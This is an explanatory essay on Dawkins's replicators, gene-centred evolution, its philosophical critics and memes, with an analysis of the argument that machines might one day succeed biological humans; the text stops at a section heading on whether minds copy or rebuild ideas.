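# Dawkins's replicators and the idea that machines could succeed biological humans

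## From genes to machines: the argument in outline

In 1976 the Oxford biologist Richard Dawkins published *The Selfish Gene*, a book about evolution for general readers. He argued that natural selection ultimately works on replicators, his word for anything that leaves copies of itself, by whatever mechanism. Genes are the familiar example, and plants and animals are their means of reaching the next generation.

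Dawkins's idea of the replicator doesn't depend on DNA. If it holds for anything that leaves copies, it ought to hold for tunes, computer files and perhaps machines too. From the 1980s on, people working on artificial intelligence, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in software and hardware) concluded from this that a new kind of replicator might one day displace DNA. They thought machines might then replace biological humans as the leading form of intelligent life. This replacement is called succession. Some of these writers predicted it, some looked forward to it, and some wanted to prevent it.

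### Genes and natural selection

A gene is a stretch of DNA, the long molecule that carries inheritance in every plant and animal. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, and the cell can copy their order and use it as a template for building proteins. Different individuals may carry different versions, or alleles, of the same gene at the same place on a chromosome. One human gene, for instance, has alleles for blood groups A, B and O. New alleles arise by mutation, a change in the order of the units, often caused by a copying error. These errors are rare, partly because cells find and repair them.

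Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that some of the differences pass to their offspring, and that some of these inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Suppose that one bacterium in a thousand carries an allele that lets it leave 1 per cent more descendants in each generation than non-carriers. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.01 per generation, and after about 700 generations the carriers make up half the population. If the bacteria divide every half hour, this takes about two weeks, and it requires no intention on the part of any bacterium.

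### The dispute over what adaptations are for

An adaptation is a feature, such as an eye or a wing, that selection has built up because of what it does. In the 1960s biologists disagreed about who or what adaptations benefit. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in 1962 that many animals limit their breeding so that their group does not exhaust its food. The ornithologist David Lack thought that a bird lays the number of eggs from which it can raise the most surviving young, and that apparent restraint therefore serves the parent's own reproduction.

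Breeding restraint that benefits the group can be undermined from within. An unrestrained breeder in a restrained population leaves more offspring than the others, and its offspring inherit the habit. After enough generations restraint disappears, even if everyone is worse off without it. Restraint could still persist if restrained groups outlived unrestrained ones, but this would have to happen faster than unrestrained breeding spreads within the restrained groups. The American biologist George Williams argued in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that this happens only in rare circumstances.

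Williams then asked a similar question about the individual. A body dies and is never made again. In sexual species, its full set of genes does not survive either, because each egg or sperm carries only a shuffled half. A short stretch of DNA, however, can come through the shuffling whole and last for thousands of generations. Williams therefore defined a gene as hereditary information for which the strength of selection, for or against, is several or many times the information's own rate of change. An allele with a 1 per cent advantage and one mutation in every 100,000 copyings meets this definition, since its advantage is a thousand times its mutation rate. The whole genome of a rabbit does not, because sex breaks it up in every generation.

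That definition doesn't mention chemistry, so things not made of DNA can count as genes in Williams's sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) points out. Williams called genes "cybernetic abstractions", after cybernetics, the post-war study of control and communication in animals and machines. By then, biologists had been borrowing from information theory for almost two decades. Dawkins took the borrowing literally. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) he described willow seeds drifting past in their fluff. Most of the falling material is cellulose, but the DNA is what matters, so he wrote that it was raining programs and that this "couldn't be any plainer if it were raining floppy disks."

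According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is most likely that no current version of information theory can handle "information" as biologists use the word. Some biologists, including John Maynard Smith, were content to leave the word informal or to wait for a better theory. More damagingly, the philosopher James Griesemer argued in 2005 that a theory of genes general enough to cover culture has to drop all reference to concrete mechanism, and may then explain nothing about cause and effect in actual organisms. This objection is strongest against the argument about machines. The abstraction that lets a computer file count as a sort of gene also leaves out energy, raw materials and repair, and a contest between machines and living things would surely depend on those.

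Dawkins's other main source was the British biologist W. D. Hamilton. Hamilton's puzzle was self-sacrifice. A worker ant raises the queen's young and usually has none of her own, so how could selection favour a gene that makes her do it? His answer, in papers of 1963 and 1964, was that copies of the gene also sit in her relatives. Biologists call this kin selection, and it comes with a simple rule. Let *C* be what an act costs the helper, counted in offspring, let *B* be what the recipient gains, and let *p* be the probability that the recipient has inherited a copy of the same gene. The gene for helping spreads when

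*pB* > *C*

For full siblings *p* is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8. An act that leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more will therefore spread if the recipients are siblings (1.5 is more than 1) and die out if they are cousins (0.375 is less). The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had made the same calculation when he joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins.

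Hamilton anticipated most of Dawkins's argument by giving the helper's own survival no special status. In his calculation, the helper is one of several individuals that carry copies of the gene.

### *The Selfish Gene*

Dawkins's preface names Williams, Hamilton, Maynard Smith and Robert Trivers as the dominant figures behind the theory, which he did not claim to have discovered. He argued without compromise that adaptations exist because they helped genes to spread, and that when what helps a gene spread conflicts with what benefits the organism, the gene's spread explains the result. He called organisms "survival machines". In *A Survival Machine*, a chapter on the science and ideas website Edge, he later explained the theory in terms of ancestry. Apart from new mutations, every gene that exists today has passed through an unbroken line of bodies that reproduced, so the world is full of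 genes that are good at building such bodies.

In the book, Dawkins also uses Maynard Smith's game of hawks and doves to show that selection does not act for the good of the species. Two animals compete for a prize. Hawks fight until they win or are seriously injured, while doves only posture and run away if attacked. Dawkins gave 50 points for winning, 0 for losing, minus 100 for injury and minus 10 for time wasted on a long display. If every animal is a dove, each averages 15 points per contest. But a single hawk among doves gets 50 every time, so hawks multiply until they often meet and fight each other. The population settles at seven hawks to five doves, with an average of 6.25 points. Every animal averages less than it would in a population of doves, but none can gain by switching.

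"Selfish" is a metaphor, since genes have no motives, and much of *The Selfish Gene* explains why animals help one another. Dawkins complained that many critics read the book by title only, and he came to think that *The Immortal Gene*, which the publisher Tom Maschler had suggested to him, might have been a better title.

The book still reached a very large public. Oxford University Press has issued four editions, the latest in 2016. Maynard Smith thought it unusual among popular books in making an original contribution to biology, and the novelist Ian McEwan credited it with drawing a younger generation into the subject. Some readers in engineering and computing applied its idea to machines. Dawkins's wording made this easier, because "replicator" was a broader term than he strictly needed. In 1976 he defined a gene as a piece of chromosome, a narrower definition than Williams's, but "replicator"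 could cover other things as well as genes. In the last chapter he applied it to the meme, a unit of culture that spreads from mind to mind by copying.

Critics attacked this step in the argument. In a famously harsh article, the moral philosopher Mary Midgley (1979) complained that classing genes as "replicators" took Dawkins away from the facts and into metaphysics, which he would have to learn to do or else give up. Her tone was unfair, but her observation was good. Biologists have found that DNA is copied, but the idea that it belongs to a general category, which might have other members, is a proposal that needs an argument.

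The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould raised a different objection, that selection acts on bodies and counting genes is only bookkeeping. In his view, gene frequencies record the outcome and do not cause it. Dawkins thought a difference in genes counts as a cause if it changes a body's chances, which is how people use "cause" when they speak of odds. The two can probably agree on everything that happens among ants, but the choice between their views matters more for machines. If bodies cause the outcome, a new replicator's success would depend on what its machines can do in the world, and we would learn rather little from how fast it is copied.

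### The four steps

The argument that leads from genes to succession is short:

1. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies that last.
2. What leaves copies need not be DNA.
3. A kind of replicator that copies faster than an older kind could displace it.
4. Machines could carry that faster kind.

If all four are true, something that machines carry could replace DNA, and machines could replace humans, whose bodies exist to carry DNA.

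Some of these steps are more secure than others. The first is widely accepted for genes, though philosophers still dispute whether selection needs replicators at all or only parents and offspring that resemble each other. The second follows easily from a definition such as Williams's, but a definition cannot show that anything other than genes fits it, or that whatever fits can build eyes and wings. The third is a claim about competition, and faster copying is not enough to establish it. Chain letters can double in number many thousands of times faster than elephants, but they have not displaced elephants because the two do not need the same things. The fourth is a matter of engineering, which Dawkins raised in 1986 as a speculation about computers.

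The argument is also a chain of four claims about what could happen, so it shows at most that machines could succeed humans, not that they will. The last step has a gap, because succession through replicators requires copying and intelligence to arrive together, and they might not. A new replicator, such as an artificial microbe, might crowd out DNA without being intelligent, and an intelligent machine might take charge of the world without ever copying itself.

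### Two senses of "replicator"

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from the word "replicator". Biologists, following Dawkins, use it for the thing that is copied, while engineers use it for a machine that builds another machine like itself. The engineers' usage has a separate history. In 1958 the chemist Homer Jacobson built a working model of reproduction from toy trains and electronic circuits, and the mathematician John von Neumann developed a theory of self-reproducing automata, published in 1966. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this work as a research programme parallel to the one in biology. "Self-reproducing machine" is a less confusing term for the engineers' meaning.

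An office photocopier illustrates the difference between the two senses. The page on the glass is a replicator in Dawkins's sense because it gets copied, although it does none of the copying. The photocopier does the copying but doesn't make another photocopier, so it is a replicator in neither sense. Genes are like the page, since DNA needs the machinery of a cell to copy it. Some critics mistakenly took Dawkins to believe that a strand of DNA on a glass slide would start multiplying by itself. A bacterium is much closer to what an engineer means by a replicator, since it builds a whole second bacterium.

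Arguments about machines confuse the two senses of "replicator" in both directions. One mistake is to conclude that factories able to build factories would evolve, on the grounds that they would be replicators and replicators evolve by natural selection. If each factory checked its stored plans against several backups and scrapped any copy with an error, the factories would never vary, and selection would have nothing to work on, however many there were. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a program is good at spreading itself because people have copied it a million times, which does make it a replicator in Dawkins's sense. A million people may simply have wanted it, in which case the copying will stop if they stop wanting it.

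## Replicators and vehicles

Dawkins introduced the replicator in 1976 in an account of the origin of life, supposing that a molecule able to copy itself formed by accident in the ancient seas and that evolution began there. By 1982 he defined a replicator more widely, as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces these words to his second book, *The Extended Phenotype*, but *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) credits them to his first.

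The molecule in the story copies itself, but under the wider definition anything may do the copying, as a photocopier does for a page. In *The Replicator in Retrospect*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2000) thought "replicatee" would often be a better word than "replicator". He defined Y as a replicate of X if Y resembles X in the relevant respects and X helped to cause Y in a way that accounts for the resemblance. Two new coins from the same die are not replicates of each other, because neither helped to cause the other.

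The phrase "relevant respects" leaves open which similarities count. A photocopy of a poem keeps the words but loses the texture of the paper, and no two pages match under a microscope. The choice is easy for DNA, since each position holds one of only four units, but for a custom or a tool somebody has to decide how similar a copy must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that without a principled way to decide, the claim that replication is fundamental to evolution becomes arbitrary.

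Dawkins expected evolution to follow almost automatically from the definition of a replicator. In the manifesto that closes later editions of *The Selfish Gene*, excerpted in Quotables' *selfish gene summary* (2018), he argued that a replicator, once it exists, can give rise to an indefinitely large set of copies. No copying process is perfect, so varieties appear among the copies. Some varieties lose the ability to replicate and die out, and the rest compete.

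### Longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity

A replicator does better the longer it lasts, the more copies it leaves in a given time and the more closely those copies match it. Dawkins called these properties longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity.

Longevity mostly means the survival of a line of copies, since no single molecule of DNA lasts long. A cell copies its DNA by separating the two strands and building a new partner for each, so each copy contains only half of the old material. After ten rounds there are 1,024 copies, and at most two contain any of the original material. The order of the units persists through this copying, so Dawkins could write that a selfish gene is "all replicas of a particular bit of DNA, distributed throughout the world".

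Fecundity works like compound interest. Suppose there are 1,000 each of two types, and that in every round of copying the number of type A grows by a factor of 1.10 while type B just replaces itself, a factor of 1.00. After *t* rounds, A's share of the total is

1.10ᵗ ÷ (1.10ᵗ + 1)

This comes to 72 per cent after 10 rounds, 92 per cent after 25 and 99.2 per cent after 50. Type B still numbers 1,000 after 50 rounds, out of a total of about 118,000. If there were room for only 2,000 and accidents removed the surplus at random, the shares would be about the same, but B would number about 17.

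Greater longevity can make up for lower fecundity in this calculation. If nine of every ten copies survive a round and the original ten leave two new copies, the growth factor is 1.10. It is also 1.10 if only five survive but the original ten leave six new copies.

So far the copying has been perfect. If a message has 100 symbols and each is copied correctly 99 per cent of the time, the chance that a copy is intact, with all 100 symbols right, is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If two copies replace each original, an intact message leaves on average 2 × 0.366 = 0.73 intact copies. The number of intact messages falls from 1,000 to about 730 after one round and 44 after ten, by which time there are over a million messages and nearly all contain errors.

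The general condition for intact messages to hold their own is

*k* × *q*ⁿ > 1

where *k* is the number of messages that each one leaves per round, *q* is the accuracy per symbol and *n* is the number of symbols. There are several ways to rescue the 100-symbol message. With three copies in place of two, the figure rises from 0.73 to 1.10. If the original survives alongside its two copies, it is 1.73. With an accuracy of 99.9 per cent, it is 1.81. Or the message could be shorter, and 68 symbols is the most that two copies at 99 per cent accuracy can sustain.

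Extra copies can't make up for poor accuracy in a long message. If each symbol is copied with 99.9 per cent accuracy, a message of a million symbols would be copied without error less than once in 10⁴³⁴ attempts. Anything that carries a lot of information therefore needs very accurate copying, or a way of correcting errors, before fecundity helps much.

Poor fidelity can also cancel out an advantage. Suppose type A from the first example is a 100-symbol message copied with 99.9 per cent accuracy per symbol, while type B is always copied perfectly. About 90.5 per cent of A's copies are intact, and 1.10 × 0.905 is 0.995, so A slowly becomes rarer relative to B despite its higher multiplier. Williams had this in mind when he required selection on a gene to be several times the gene's rate of change.

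These calculations overstate the harm done by copying errors, because they count every error as a loss. Many errors in DNA make no difference, and a very few are improvements. A replicator that was always copied perfectly would never produce these improvements, so it would stop evolving.

### Active or passive, germ-line or dead-end

If a photocopied page counts as a replicator, almost everything does, so Dawkins needed narrower classes. He devoted a chapter of *The Extended Phenotype* to the "active germ-line replicator."

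An active replicator influences its own chance of being copied. DNA that leads a cell to make a protein is active, because the protein affects the body, and the body's survival and reproduction affect whether the DNA is copied. A passive replicator has no such influence. The usual example is a stretch of DNA that the cell never transcribes. A germ-line replicator could be the ancestor of an indefinitely long line of copies, while a dead-end replicator can leave only a limited number.

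A photocopied page can be an active or passive replicator, and either kind can be germ-line or dead-end. If office rules require a copy of the minutes for everyone at the meeting, the wording does not affect the number of copies, so the page is passive. If staff copy a page of jokes because the jokes are good, the page is active. Whether the page is also germ-line depends on the machine. If each copy were made from the previous one and the machine blurred the text a little each time, the text would eventually become unreadable and the line of copies would end.

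The DNA in a muscle cell of a chicken's wing is active, since it helps to build the wing, but it is dead-end, because the cell's descendants can divide only a limited number of times and all die with the bird. The DNA in the hen's egg cell is germ-line even if the egg is eaten, because the class depends on whether the DNA could be passed on to later generations. Freitas and Merkle quote the philosopher Robert Brandon's remark that a gene in a sperm that never fertilises an egg is still a germ-line replicator.

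The DNA in a hen's wing and the DNA in her eggs descend from the same fertilised cell and, apart from rare errors, carry the same information. If the wing helps her escape a fox, the copies in her eggs survive. Wings therefore evolved because they helped DNA outside the wing survive.

Selection can work on dead-end replicators too. When an infection starts, certain genes in white blood cells called B cells mutate at a very high rate. The cells whose antibodies bind best to the invader multiply, so the antibodies bind more tightly as the infection goes on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a selection process with all the usual features, except that the results disappear when the animal dies. Some mothers pass a little of this protection to their young, but the young soon replace it with their own. An adaptation that takes a million years to build therefore needs a germ-line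 replicator.

### Why the stick insect does not count

Some stick insects reproduce without males. A daughter develops from an unfertilised egg, has essentially the same genes as her mother and looks just like her. It seems natural to call her a copy and her mother a replicator.

Dawkins refused to call an asexual stick insect a replicator. His usual reason for excluding organisms is that sex breaks up their combination of genes in every generation, but this does not apply to an insect that reproduces without sex. He argued instead that her daughters inherit changes to the genes in her egg cells but not changes to her body. If she loses a leg, her daughters still hatch with six, whereas a mutation in her egg cells that alters the shape of a leg passes to her daughters and to their daughters. He concluded that the whole genome of an asexual animal can be a replicator, but the animal itself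 is not one because each generation builds its body afresh.

This is hard to derive from Dawkins's definition of a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". The philosopher David Hull counted asexual organisms as replicators, and so did Godfrey-Smith, because a mother stick insect causes her daughter to resemble her. (This reasoning doesn't extend to organisms with two parents, because neither parent is responsible for the overall likeness.) Brandon objected that one can easily imagine a replicator that repairs itself and so doesn't pass on every change. Freitas and Merkle report his objection because it could apply to machines. DNA is rather like this, since cells repair most damage to it before they copy it, and nobody concludes that DNA is not a replicator.

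Dawkins could answer that offspring inherit some changes to DNA but almost never inherit changes to a body. Biologists have found exceptions in some inherited chemical marks, which change how a gene is used without changing its sequence. Godfrey-Smith put the matter better by saying that a thing is a replicator with respect to some changes and not others. A stick insect's genome is a replicator with respect to the order of its units, but her body is not one with respect to the number of her legs. Checking whether a change reaches the next generation is more useful than the definition this test was supposed to support, and it also works on machines. If a robot builds another robot from stored plans, the new robot inherits an error in the plans but not a dent in the first robot, so the plans are the replicator.

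### Vehicles and interactors

Dawkins called the stick insect a vehicle rather than a replicator, and described a vehicle as "a machine programmed to preserve and propagate the replicators which ride inside it". His paper *Replicators and Vehicles* (1982) opens with a discussion of what various things are for. In its account, wings are for flying, webs are for catching insects, and adaptations are for preserving DNA, but DNA "just is" and has no purpose of its own.

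Dawkins later considered vehicles even less important. A spider's web is as much an effect of the spider's genes as its legs are, although the web is outside the body. He concluded that the effects of genes matter most, wherever they occur, and that the bundling of genes into bodies is secondary. In 1994 he wrote that he had "coined the term 'vehicle' not to praise it but to bury it".

Hull had paired "replicator" with a different term, "interactor", in 1980. An interactor is an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that makes some replicators get copied more than others. For example, birds see pale moths more easily than dark ones on sooty tree trunks and eat them. The moths are the interactors, and the genes for their colour are the replicators. Hull thought that people who argued about "the unit of selection" were often asking two questions at once: what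 gets copied, and what interacts with the environment.

"Vehicle" and "interactor" both fit the moth, but only "interactor" fits when nothing carries the replicator or grows from it. Some stretches of DNA spread by inserting extra copies into the same genome, and some genes get into more than their fair share of eggs or sperm. In these cases the DNA is its own interactor. A beehive can also be an interactor, even though its bees carry different sets of genes. Hull's term is safer for machines because a program can affect the world through a computer it did not build.

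### The case that replicators drive evolution

Dawkins used these distinctions to argue that replicators drive evolution and organisms do not. His argument has four premises:

1. Selection takes many generations to build an adaptation, so it needs something that lasts, in the form of copies, for many generations.
2. Genes last in this way, and organisms do not.
3. A gene spreads or disappears because of its own effects on the world.
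4. The resulting adaptations are for the good of whatever lasts, which means the gene.

All four premises have met serious objections. The premise about lasting copies is easiest to take last, because the objection to it would change the subject most.

### Genes and the rest of development

Developmental systems theory, which Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths, Russell Gray and others worked out from the 1980s on, challenges the claim that only genes last. An animal develops from its genes together with the machinery of the egg cell, the right temperature, a nest, often parental care and much else. These theorists deny that genes have a special place among these causes. In their view, what replicates is the whole life cycle. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a similar objection in 1991. Proteins do the work of copying genes, he wrote, so if anything replicates itself, it is the organism.

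It is hard to treat the life cycle as the replicator because sex breaks up life cycles too. Godfrey-Smith pointed out that two parents start each turn of the cycle, and that in a varied population each turn is as unrepeatable as an organism. Griffiths and Gray sometimes allowed that any part of the cycle that reliably recurs is a replicator, but that would make thumbs and stomachs replicators, and the word would not be much use.

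Godfrey-Smith settled most of this dispute by separating two questions. The first is why children have thumbs at all, which the whole process of development explains. The second is why an unusually shaped thumb runs in a particular family, and the usual answer is a gene that passed the difference on. Replicators explain the inheritance of differences, but they need not control development, and he rejected Dawkins's stronger claim that replicators are the ultimate controllers of what evolution produces.

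Things other than genes can sometimes pass on differences. Kim Sterelny, Kelly Smith and Michael Dickison argued in 1996 that a burrow that successive generations live in can be a replicator. Dawkins would say that the burrow is an effect of genes for burrowing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any case that fits one description can be restated in the other. That claim seems too generous to Dawkins, because if a rockfall deepens one burrow and later occupants keep it deep, they inherit an advantage over their neighbours without any difference in genes.

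Sterelny and his colleagues also required that a replicator come from a process whose biological function is copying. Godfrey-Smith rejected this requirement because evolution has to explain how such processes first arose. Selection could not have started if it needed replicators that only earlier selection could produce.

### Bookkeeping and averages

Gould criticized gene counting as bookkeeping to challenge the idea that a gene spreads because of its own effects. In a 1977 essay, he argued that selection could act on genes one at a time only if each gene had its own separate piece of the body, and development does not work like that.

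For Dawkins, the difference an allele makes to a body's chances of surviving and reproducing could be an average across the circumstances in which it occurs, so his argument didn't require each gene to build a separate part of the body. Those circumstances include other genes, which he compared to temperature, food and predators.

Philosophers then argued for years about whether such an average is a real cause. The sickle-cell allele shows why. A person with one copy has some protection from malaria, while a person with two has a severe blood disease. In an invented example, 90 of every 100 children with no copy survive, as do all 100 with one copy and 20 with two. While the sickle allele is rare, say 1 per cent of the alleles at that place on the chromosome, it is almost always paired with a normal allele. Its carriers' survival then averages 99 per cent, against 90 per cent for carriers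 of the normal allele. If it made up 30 per cent, it would often be paired with another copy of itself, and the averages would be 76 per cent for the sickle allele and 93 per cent for the normal one. The sickle allele therefore spreads when it is rare, declines when it is common and settles at about 11 per cent.

Both sides can do this calculation. Gould's defenders can argue that the allele's chemistry stays the same, and that its "effect on survival" changes from good to bad only because the mixture of bodies changes. Dawkins's defenders can reply that any cause depends on its background, and that the averages correctly predict where the allele will settle. According to Godfrey-Smith, the dispute never reached a consensus. For a new kind of replicator, how fast it has spread so far is an average over past circumstances, and may be a poor guide once the replicator is common enough to have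 changed them.

### Who benefits

Evidence may not be able to settle whether adaptations are "for" genes. Maynard Smith, who sided with Dawkins in rejecting explanations based on the good of the group, wrote in a review that he preferred to think of individual advantage, while Dawkins preferred to think only of replicator advantage. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argued that the question of who benefits from an adaptation is separate from the questions of what gets copied and what interacts with the environment.

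Godfrey-Smith denied that this further question has a factual answer. Eyes enabled animals to see, animals that saw well left more offspring, and genes for good eyes became common. Someone who knows all that has nothing left to discover about who the "ultimate beneficiary" was. He thought Dawkins's talk of benefit, and of replicators as programmers, attributed a kind of agency to genes and was the real source of the moral and political tone many readers heard in Dawkins's books.

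Dawkins is right that genes can spread while harming the bodies that carry them. In house mice, for example, a stretch of chromosome called the *t* haplotype can reach 90 per cent or more of a male's offspring, even though males with two copies are sterile or die before birth. Biologists can predict this by considering what gets copied, but not by considering what is good for mice. But they can predict it just as well without assuming that anything is for the sake of the gene.

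### Selection without replicators

The most fundamental objection is that natural selection may not need replicators. The usual conditions for selection, which Lewontin set out in 1970, require inheritance but not copying. Offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which two asexual parents have sizes 0.75 and 1, an average of 0.875. Selection favours larger size. The smaller parent leaves three offspring, of sizes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95, while the larger leaves four, of sizes 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. The average rises to about 0.879, even though inheritance is so loose that the smaller parent has no offspring of its own size. If the two parents had left equal numbers of offspring, the average would have stayed at 0.875, so the increase is entirely due to selection.

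The increase is also tiny. The parents differed by 0.25, but their two sets of offspring differ by only 0.05 on average. If inheritance stays this loose, the gap will be about 0.01 a generation later. A lucky improvement in one family would fade before another could be added to it, so it is difficult to see how an eye could evolve this way. The example shows that some selection can happen without replicators, but it does not show that complicated adaptations can evolve without them.

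Some selection can even happen without reproduction. For example, suppose two kinds of droplet start with 1,000 each and never multiply, and one kind loses 10 per cent of its number each hour while the other loses 20 per cent. After ten hours the tougher kind makes up 76 per cent of the remaining droplets, but only 456 of the original 2,000 are left. Such a process can sort the existing droplets, but eventually none remain. Dawkins accepted something like this in 1976, when he called the survival of the fittest a special case of the survival of the stable.

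James Griesemer objected that the information view of genes neglects mechanism, and he wanted to replace replication with reproduction. In his account, a parent gives some of its own material to its offspring, which then develop until they can do the same. A dividing cell is the obvious model. Copying from a code is a specialised form of reproduction that appeared only after codes had evolved. Since a computer file shares no material with its copy on another machine, Griesemer's account would seem to rule out most of the candidates proposed as successors to DNA.

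Viruses are a problem for the requirement that offspring be made partly of material from their parents. A retrovirus stores its genes as RNA, a close relative of DNA. The cell it infects converts them into DNA and then makes new RNA from that DNA, and each new virus gets a new coat. Godfrey-Smith noted that the new strand is never a material part of the old one, and yet retroviruses obviously evolve. Griesemer later replied that critics had read too much into the requirement, and that his main concern was that parents cause their offspring. If that is all he requires, files can count as reproducers after all. In a later book, Godfrey-Smith classed viruses and chromosomes as "scaffolded" reproducers, which depend on something else to reproduce them, and files would presumably belong in that class too.

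Defenders of the replicator have two decent replies to these criticisms. Pierrick Bourrat suggested that any difference between offspring and their parents is a kind of mutation, so loose inheritance is selection mixed with something else, and replicators would show what selection does on its own. The second reply comes from Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who in 1995 distinguished replicators that can exist in only a few forms from those with an indefinitely large number, and argued that evolution keeps producing new things only with the second sort. As far as they could tell, only DNA and its chemical relatives can reliably pass on such an open range of forms in living things, and only human language has comparable power. Godfrey-Smith held that replicators are not strictly necessary, but allowed that inheritance without them may only ever have a limited role in a world like ours.

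Bourrat also built computer models in which offspring at first did not resemble their parents and small mutations could make inheritance more or less accurate. The populations tended to evolve towards replication. If that is right, Dawkins has the order wrong, and selection produced replicators rather than starting with them. Replicators would still be just as important to what happened afterwards.

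### What a non-biological candidate needs

A candidate replicator that is not made of DNA, such as a tune, a factory or an AI system, needs a line of descent in which earlier members explain the features of later ones. It does not have to copy itself, share material with its copies or build its own vehicle. A flame can light a thousand others, but it is not a replicator because their colour and size depend on the fuel and the air, not on the flame that lit them. The line of descent may pass through different physical forms. For example, a young bird hears a song, stores it as a pattern in its brain and sings it the following year, and a change at any point can reach the next bird. If a feature recurs because dozens of causes blend together, there may be no line of descent to trace.

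Copying must be accurate enough, given the length of what is copied, for an intact original to leave more than one intact copy per round. Some changes must still occur and be inherited, and the number of generations must have no fixed limit. A factory can make millions of products from one unchanging master drawing without any evolution, because no product is the ancestor of another.

The changes must then affect how much the candidate is copied, through some kind of interactor. If people copy every version equally, or choose between versions for reasons unrelated to their content, the candidate is passive and only chance will change it.

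Finally, the candidate needs a great many possible forms if evolution is to keep producing new things. A switch with three positions would soon run out of new ones, whereas a 100-unit stretch of DNA has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, about 10⁶⁰, of which only a tiny fraction could ever arise. A candidate that isn't copied accurately enough might still evolve a little, as the seven offspring of the two unequal parents did, but its improvements would tend to fade within a few generations.

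## Memes and other replicators that are not genes

In the last chapter of the 1976 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins argued that a second replicator already exists. He proposed to stop treating the gene as the sole basis for thinking about evolution. Genes matter because they are replicators, he wrote, and DNA happens to be the replicator that prevails on this planet. Life elsewhere might use silicon, or even electronic circuits with no chemistry at all. If he had to bet on one law that holds for all life, it would be that life evolves because some replicating entities survive better than others.

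Dawkins found the second replicator on Earth in human culture. Chaucer could not hold a conversation with a modern English speaker, although only about twenty generations separate them and each generation could talk to the next. Dawkins thought language changes orders of magnitude faster than genes do, and the roboticist Hans Moravec later used this contrast in his forecasts about machines.

### Universal Darwinism

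In his 1983 paper "Universal Darwinism", Dawkins argued more generally that Darwinian selection is the only possible explanation for adaptive complexity on any planet. Something has adaptive complexity if, like an eye, it has many parts arranged so that together they do something useful. The main rival was the theory, associated with Lamarck, that animals pass on improvements they acquire during life. But although using a muscle makes it bigger, using an eye doesn't make its lens clearer. Also, most acquired changes are injuries and wear, so an animal would need a way to pass on only the improvements, and that ability would itself have had to evolve by selection.

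Biologists and philosophers still argue about whether selection is the only source of adaptation. The Cambridge Philosophical Society's lecture summary *Universal Darwinism* defends a weaker claim, that every adaptation required some interplay of variation and selection at some point in its history. This version fits machines better. A jet engine is complex and useful, but its complexity came from engineers, whose brains had evolved. A complicated machine is therefore evidence of selection somewhere in its past, but not evidence that machines of its kind evolve.

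The British psychologist Susan Blackmore (2018), in *Gene and Meme*, uses the name "universal Darwinism" for a different claim, that evolution is inevitable wherever information is copied with variation and selection. The argument for succession depends on something like Blackmore's principle. It also requires the resulting evolution to produce extensive change, which neither claim guarantees.

### What a meme is

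Dawkins called the new replicator the meme. He shortened the word from "mimeme", which comes from a Greek root for imitation, so that it would sound like "gene". A meme is a unit of culture that passes from brain to brain by imitation, in a broad sense that includes speech and writing. His examples include tunes, catchphrases, clothes fashions and ways of building arches.

One of Dawkins's examples is the saddleback, a bird that lives on islands off New Zealand. P. F. Jenkins found about nine songs on one island, and each male sang only one or a few of them. Young males learn their songs from neighbours. Jenkins compared fathers with sons and showed that the songs are not inherited genetically. Occasionally a bird gets a song wrong, for instance by repeating a note or leaving some out, and younger birds then learn the new version, which can last for years. The songs are copied and their variations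 are passed on, but nothing in the example indicates that one song spread because of how it sounded.

"Auld Lang Syne" illustrates how one version of a meme can replace another. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but most people sing "For the sake of auld lang syne". In a note to the 1989 edition, Dawkins suggested that the extra words spread because the *s* and *k* of "sake" carry over other voices. If one singer in a crowded room adds the words by mistake, a child learning the song hears them and sings them next time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one singer in 1,000 uses the longer line, and that each such singer teaches it to three learners for every two taught by a singer of the original. The ratio of longer to shorter then grows by half each round, and the longer line is in the majority after 18 rounds, which is less than a human generation if each round is one New Year's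 Eve.

The two versions of the line compete for the same place in the song, rather like alleles. Most memes have no such place to compete for. Dawkins thought they compete instead for airtime, shelf space and attention, since a brain can do only one or a few things at once.

### Spreading without helping the carrier

The extra words in "Auld Lang Syne" do not benefit the people who sing them. Priestly celibacy, another of Dawkins's examples, also prevents its carriers from passing on their genes. A gene for celibacy would normally die out. But suppose marriage takes up time that a priest could spend influencing boys who have not yet decided what to do with their lives. Celibate priests might then recruit more successors than married ones, and the habit would spread although celibates have no children.

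Dawkins only supposed this, but the Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, are a real example. They grew to several thousand members in the nineteenth century by taking in converts and orphans, and had almost disappeared by the end of the twentieth. A meme can spread even if it makes its carriers have fewer children, but only as long as new carriers keep joining from outside the group.

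Some of Dawkins's colleagues wanted to trace every custom back to a genetic advantage. They argued that an idea's appeal depends on people's brains, which were shaped by selection on genes. Charles Lumsden and E. O. Wilson wrote in 1981 that genes keep culture "on a leash". Dawkins replied that biologists explain things by genetic advantage only because genes are replicators, so an advantage to another replicator could also be an explanation, even if it did not benefit genes. Blackmore's favourite evidence for this is contraception, which people all over the world have copied from one another even though it directly reduces how many genes they pass on.

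Both sides can be right. Averaged over everything people learn from others, the ability to learn this way may well leave them with more surviving children, while many of the particular things they learn do not. Whether culture could ever displace genes altogether is a much bigger question.

### Do minds copy ideas or rebuild them?

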